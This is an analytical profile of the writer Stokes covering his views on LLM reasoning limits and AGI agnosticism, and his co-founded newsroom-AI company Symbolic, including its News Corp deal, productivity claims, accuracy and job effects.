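Stokes has never dismissed what LLMs can do. He writes that models trained only to predict the next piece of text can reason and solve problems if people ask in the right way, and that "it's not a parlor trick". In May 2025 he traced the history of reasoning models from Claude Shannon's work in the late 1940s to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to YesPress, his view that DeepSeek changes the case for restricting chip exports, because of the computing power used to produce answers, drew considerable attention. The case could become weaker or stronger, since such models depend less on one enormous training run but still need a great many chips for wide use.

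In July he took up the other side in "The Latent State Window and the Limits of Reasoning in LLMs", a post for paying subscribers about recent research papers. A latent state is information that a system holds without writing it down. For example, someone who thinks of a number between one and ten can remember it through a series of questions. When LLMs of that time were asked to do the same, they had no written number to refer to, and their answers often didn't fit any single number. Written reasoning helps because it records the state in text that the model can reread.

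But errors accumulate in long written reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without error about 37 per cent of the time, and 200 steps about 13 per cent. If its error rate also rises as the text gets longer, say by a hundredth of a percentage point per step, the figures drop to about 22 and 2 per cent. A month before Stokes's post, researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Critics answered that the tests had barred the models from using tools and limited the length of their answers.

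Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, give a theoretical account of the problem. They put an upper limit on how much changing information an LLM of the usual design can track, proportional to

*H* × log(*L*/*H*) × √*d*,

where *H* is the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that look back over earlier text, *d* is the size of each head, and *L* is the length of the text. With 32 heads, doubling the text from 32,000 to 64,000 units raises the limit by only about 10 per cent. They conclude that for exact, step-by-step tasks the model has to hand the work to a tool, such as a program that it writes and runs. So there is a real limit, but it applies to the model on its own. A system with a computer to run programs on can get around much of it.

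### "Be Not Afraid" and agnosticism about AGI

In June 2025 Stokes and the investor Julie Fredrickson gave a talk, without notes or slides, at the Doomer Optimism Campout in Story, Wyoming. They published an edited version in July as "Be Not Afraid: Gods, Monsters, and Generative AI". According to the subtitle, they handed out "AI whitepills", or reasons for hope, to farmers, academics, dissidents and admirers of "Uncle Ted" (Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against industrial society). It was a hard audience for that message. *Another life is possible*, Doomer Optimism's invitation to a similar gathering, promises discussion of transhumanism and of how "the Machine" affects families, freedom and the environment. Stokes had "Doomer" in his own social media biography, but the word probably didn't refer to AI, since he was a former editor of a site on emergency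 preparation.

These listeners worried about what machines do to human life as well as whether machines will end it. Reassurance about superintelligence would not address the first worry, because a farmer who thinks extinction very unlikely may still not want AI to teach children.

Stokes set out his view of AGI in September, in "Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI". When people asked, he had always said he was "extremely skeptical" that either was close, but he now called that answer partly "tribal". His more careful position runs as follows:

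1. He does not know whether AGI or ASI is possible.
2. He does not know when they would arrive if they are.
3. Nobody else knows either.
4. So, with some exceptions, he doesn't get worked up about them.

The first two statements are about himself. The third is true if knowing means being certain, but an uncertain forecast can still have better or worse grounds. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-four chance within two years does not claim to know, and will look more or less foolish depending on what happens.

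The step to the fourth is the weak one, for the reason his reader gave in 2023. An AI accident that would kill 10,000 people and has an even chance of happening has an expected loss of 5,000 lives. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected loss of 800,000. Not knowing whether ASI is possible is therefore no reason to ignore it. Stokes could reply that the one in 10,000 is made up, and that anyone can justify anything with invented numbers. He could also say that worrying is useless if we can't tell which action would help. Those replies have some force, but they are better reasons to be cautious about particular policies than to be calm about the risk.

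The post was still his newest on Reletter's list about seven months later, so it predates the mathematical results of 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) admired how human Alpöge's note was. The proof makes it much harder to be "extremely skeptical" that AGI is close, a position Stokes had already begun to back away from. It is also a reason not to infer too much from AI's failures on puzzles. But it doesn't settle the agnostic's question, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and much human work can't be checked that way.

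Forecasts have changed too. Zvi writes in *The Three AI Pills* that a large share of employees at the leading laboratories, and the laboratories themselves, take ASI seriously, by which he means AI that can, within our natural lifetimes, do approximately everything better than a person. These people have money and reputations at stake, and they may be wrong, but they see new models before anyone else does. Stokes can still say that none of them knows what will happen, but it is harder to say that they are talking about science fiction, as he said of the x-riskers in 2023.

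## Symbolic: AI software for newsrooms, 2024 to 2026

Stokes founded Symbolic with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay. The company sells software that journalists, corporate communications staff and public relations firms use to research, write and check text. Its name does not refer to "symbolic AI", the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules.

The business magazine Inc. dates Symbolic to 2024, in a passage reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Newsroom AI Platform Hooks Up With Dow Jones Media Empire* (2026). Mugglehead's *Rupert Murdoch’s media conglomerate employs tech startup Symbolic.ai for journalism help* gives only "the early 2020s". Inc.'s date is better because it is more precise and the magazine's reporter interviewed Wenig.

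### Devin Wenig

Wenig joined Reuters in 1993. After its merger with Thomson in 2008, he ran the combined company's financial and media businesses until 2011. He then went to eBay, where he was chief executive from July 2015 to September 2019. Wenig already knew the business of Dow Jones Newswires, which Symbolic announced as a customer in 2026, because Reuters competes with it to sell fast financial news.

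Wenig is Symbolic's chief executive and Stokes is its chief product officer. A chief product officer usually decides what the software should do and which features come first. The role suits Stokes, who has edited a news site and worked as a programmer. But Wenig does most of the public speaking, and it is hard to tell which features were Stokes's idea.

Wenig also had a difficult history with the press. In August 2019 several eBay employees harassed Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter, EcommerceBytes, covered the company. They sent the couple live cockroaches and a bloody pig mask, and some travelled from California to watch them. Seven former employees pleaded guilty and received sentences of up to 57 months in prison, according to Nate Raymond of Reuters. Prosecutors said the harassment began after Wenig texted eBay's communications chief that it was time to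 "take her down", meaning Ina Steiner.

Prosecutors never charged Wenig. His lawyers say he knew nothing about the harassment and was calling for a public relations strategy, and eBay's internal investigation found no evidence that he authorised it or knew of it beforehand. In July 2026 eBay and three former executives settled the Steiners' lawsuit for $55.7 million. Wenig agreed to pay the couple $2 million and give $1 million to a charity that protects First Amendment rights. *eBay will pay nearly $50 million* (Willingham, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged "the unprofessional tone in internal communications" by Wenig and two colleagues. Wenig called the harassment "antithetical to everything I stand for". The harassment happened about five years before he and Stokes founded Symbolic, but some newsrooms are likely to ask about it because the company wants them to trust it with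 unpublished work.

### How a story moves through the software

Symbolic says newsrooms now use many separate AI tools and lose material and time between them. Its press release, *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform*, describes one shared workspace that keeps a story's context from the first research to publication. A reporter covering a retailer's quarterly results might use it as follows.

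The reporter first loads the results statement, last year's accounts and a recording of the managers' call with analysts. The software transcribes the recording and extracts information from the documents. If a manager says the chain will close fifteen stores and the transcript has "fifty", every later step will start from the wrong number. The reporter also has to decide what is missing, such as a call to a supplier who hasn't been paid.

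Next, the reporter searches the material. Symbolic offers semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning and not only the same words. The usual method converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares the question's vector **a** with a passage's vector **b** by the cosine of the angle between them:

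similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A question about falling profit margins might have the vector (0.8, 0.6). A passage about "pressure on profitability", at (0.6, 0.8), would score 0.96, while one about a new head office, at (0.6, −0.8), would score 0. The search would find the first passage even though it doesn't contain the word "margins". A high score means only that a passage is on the subject, so the reporter still has to read it.

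The software sends each task to the AI model that suits it best. Transcription needs a speech model, a short summary can go to a cheap LLM, and a comparison of two years' accounts may need a stronger one. If 90 per cent of tasks go to a model that costs a twentieth as much as the strongest, and each task uses about the same amount of text, the bill is 14.5 per cent of what it would be if the strongest model did everything. The customer also avoids depending on one AI company. The risk is that some tasks are harder than they look. For example, a cheap model may summarise a retailer's results neatly but miss a footnote in which the retailer changes how it counts sales.

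The software then helps draft the story, using the research, the required format and the publisher's style guide. This applies Stokes's point that an LLM's output depends on its context. The software can also suggest headlines and ways to rank higher in search engines. An editor still has to decide whether the news is the rise in sales or the closure of the stores, and whether a headline that attracts readers is also fair.

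Finally, the software checks the draft's claims against the research material and "authoritative sources". If the draft reports that sales rose 12 per cent, from $3.75 billion to $4.2 billion, the software can find both figures and confirm the arithmetic. But it may also approve the fifty store closures, because the draft matches the transcript. Outside sources are much less useful for checking news than established facts, since nobody else may have published the news yet. To confirm the number of closures, someone has to listen to the recording or call the retailer.

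### The agreement with News Corp

On January 15, 2026, Symbolic announced that News Corp would begin using its software in its newsrooms, starting with Dow Jones Newswires. News Corp also owns *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and major newspapers in Britain and Australia. Wenig told Inc. that he had first contacted News Corp about a year earlier and that trials in its newsrooms had begun about six months before the announcement. According to the Inc. article, quoted in *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company* (Roush, 2026), Newswires was the only team that had officially made Symbolic a core part of its work. Each of the other News Corp newsrooms could decide whether to use the software.

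Access was broad, but confirmed use was limited to one wire service, which is a smaller step than some of the coverage suggested. Mugglehead called the deal one of the first times a publisher had put AI to work on such a large scale instead of testing it in small experiments. Symbolic says "some of the world's leading news and communications teams" use its software, but News Corp is the only customer it names in the announcement. The companies gave no price.

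Newswires was a sensible place to start because financial reporters deal with many similar documents and their customers pay for speed. But a false figure can move a share price before anyone corrects it, so an error does more harm there than in most newsrooms. Good results at Newswires would not show that the software helps a reporter whose main work is persuading frightened people to talk.

News Corp had already licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024, in a deal worth more than $250 million over several years. From Symbolic, it is buying tools to produce more articles. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, praised the Symbolic team's "deep editorial roots" and its concern for where information comes from. The praise for editorial roots fits Stokes better than Wenig, whose career has been in law and management.

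Wenig called the deal a "watershed moment" and predicted that no media or communications business would stay competitive without something similar. He also told Inc. that the industry was "technologically conservative" when it ought to be "racing" to AI. Wenig sells the software, so he benefits if newsrooms adopt it faster, and a news organisation that tests it for six months before relying on it is not obviously too cautious.

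### The productivity figures

Symbolic says its software cuts production time "by more than half across the entire workflow", and that early use at Newswires brought productivity gains of "as much as 90%" on complex research tasks. The company does not say how many tasks or people it measured, what they used before, or how many mistakes they made with and without the software.

The second claim also has two possible meanings. Productivity normally means output per hour, and a 90 per cent rise in that would cut a 60-minute task to about 32 minutes (60 / 1.9). But people often use the word to mean time saved, and a 90 per cent saving would cut the same task to 6 minutes.

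| Meaning of "90%" | Time per task | Tasks in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 60 minutes | 8 |
| Output per hour rises 90 per cent | about 32 minutes | about 15 |
| Time falls 90 per cent | 6 minutes | 80 |

Symbolic's 90 per cent figure for research probably means time saved. A 90 per cent rise in output per hour would cut the time by only 47 per cent, and it would be odd for the best result on research to be less than the "more than half" that the company claims for the whole workflow. This is only an inference, because the two figures may come from different customers.

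Even the more generous meaning has less effect on a whole story than it seems to. Engineers know the reason as Amdahl's law, a standard rule in the study of processors, Stokes's old subject. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the new time as a share of the old is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

Suppose a story takes four hours, one of which is complex research. Here *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 10, so the story now takes 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 77.5 per cent of the original time. Faster research alone would halve the total only if research took up more than 55 per cent of the original time. Symbolic's broader claim therefore also depends on large savings in transcription, drafting and checking.

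"As much as" also describes the best case. If one task in ten takes 90 per cent less time and the other nine take 10 per cent less, the average saving on tasks of equal length is 18 per cent. MediaPost's *AI Teammate* attributes the figure to the company, while Mugglehead's account says the technology "promises" it. Thomson's published endorsement includes no number.

A fair test would randomly assign similar stories to reporters with and without the software. It would measure the time until each story was fit to publish, including the editor's checks, and then count the corrections. Random assignment matters because people who can choose tend to use a new tool on the jobs it does well.

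### Accuracy and jobs

Symbolic says that important content "must be accurate 100% of the time" and that its tools let editors achieve this. No human or machine checker is that accurate, so it is more useful to ask how many errors a checker misses and how often it flags a true statement. Suppose a newsroom's drafts contain 1,000 factual claims in a day, 20 of them false. A checker that catches 90 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones will flag 18 false claims and 49 true ones. It misses two errors, and nearly three-quarters of its warnings waste an editor's time. After a few weeks, the editor may start to ignore the warnings.

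Confidentiality is a related concern. Symbolic says it does not use customers' content to train AI models. But if it sends tasks to models from several companies, those companies presumably process the text, and a reporter with a confidential source needs to know who keeps copies and for how long.

In response to worries about jobs, Symbolic says its software takes over routine work and leaves people free to report. Wenig distinguishes "pure journalism", which is interviewing people and working out what a story should argue, from the chores that surround it. At Reuters he saw reporters spend more and more of their time writing social media posts and reformatting stories. Few journalists would miss that work, but automating research is harder to justify, because a reporter who reads a dull document in full sometimes finds a story that nobody thought to search for.

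The publisher decides how to use the time saved. If ten people can do their present work in half the time, their employer can ask for more reporting, publish twice as many stories or lay off five of them. In its announcement, Symbolic suggests using the gains to increase revenue through "more and higher value content", which could mean better journalism or just more of it. Wenig's promise is plausible where managers want more reporting and can afford it. But many newsrooms have been cutting staff for years, and may well cut more if a tool makes it easier.

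### Free access for journalists out of work

In October 2026 Symbolic invited reporters, editors and producers who had lost work through a layoff, a buyout or the end of a regular contract to apply for six months of free access, according to Editor & Publisher's *Symbolic.ai offers free access to journalists out of work* (2026). They can use the software to analyse documents, organise research, draft, edit and check facts, and can take an optional introductory training session.

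Symbolic promises on its application form, *Symbolic Access for Journalists Between Jobs*, not to ask for a credit card, a sales meeting or publicity in return. It relies on applicants to be honest and won't ask for a layoff notice or contact a former employer. It acknowledges that journalists disagree about AI, and tells them that "reporting, verification and editorial judgment remain in your hands".

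The offer is useful to a freelancer who has lost access to an employer's transcription and research tools. It is also good marketing, because a journalist who gets used to the software may recommend it at the next job. The form does not list a price for access after six months. Symbolic designed the product for teams, in which an editor can catch what the reporter and the software missed, so a journalist working alone has to do the editor's check as well.
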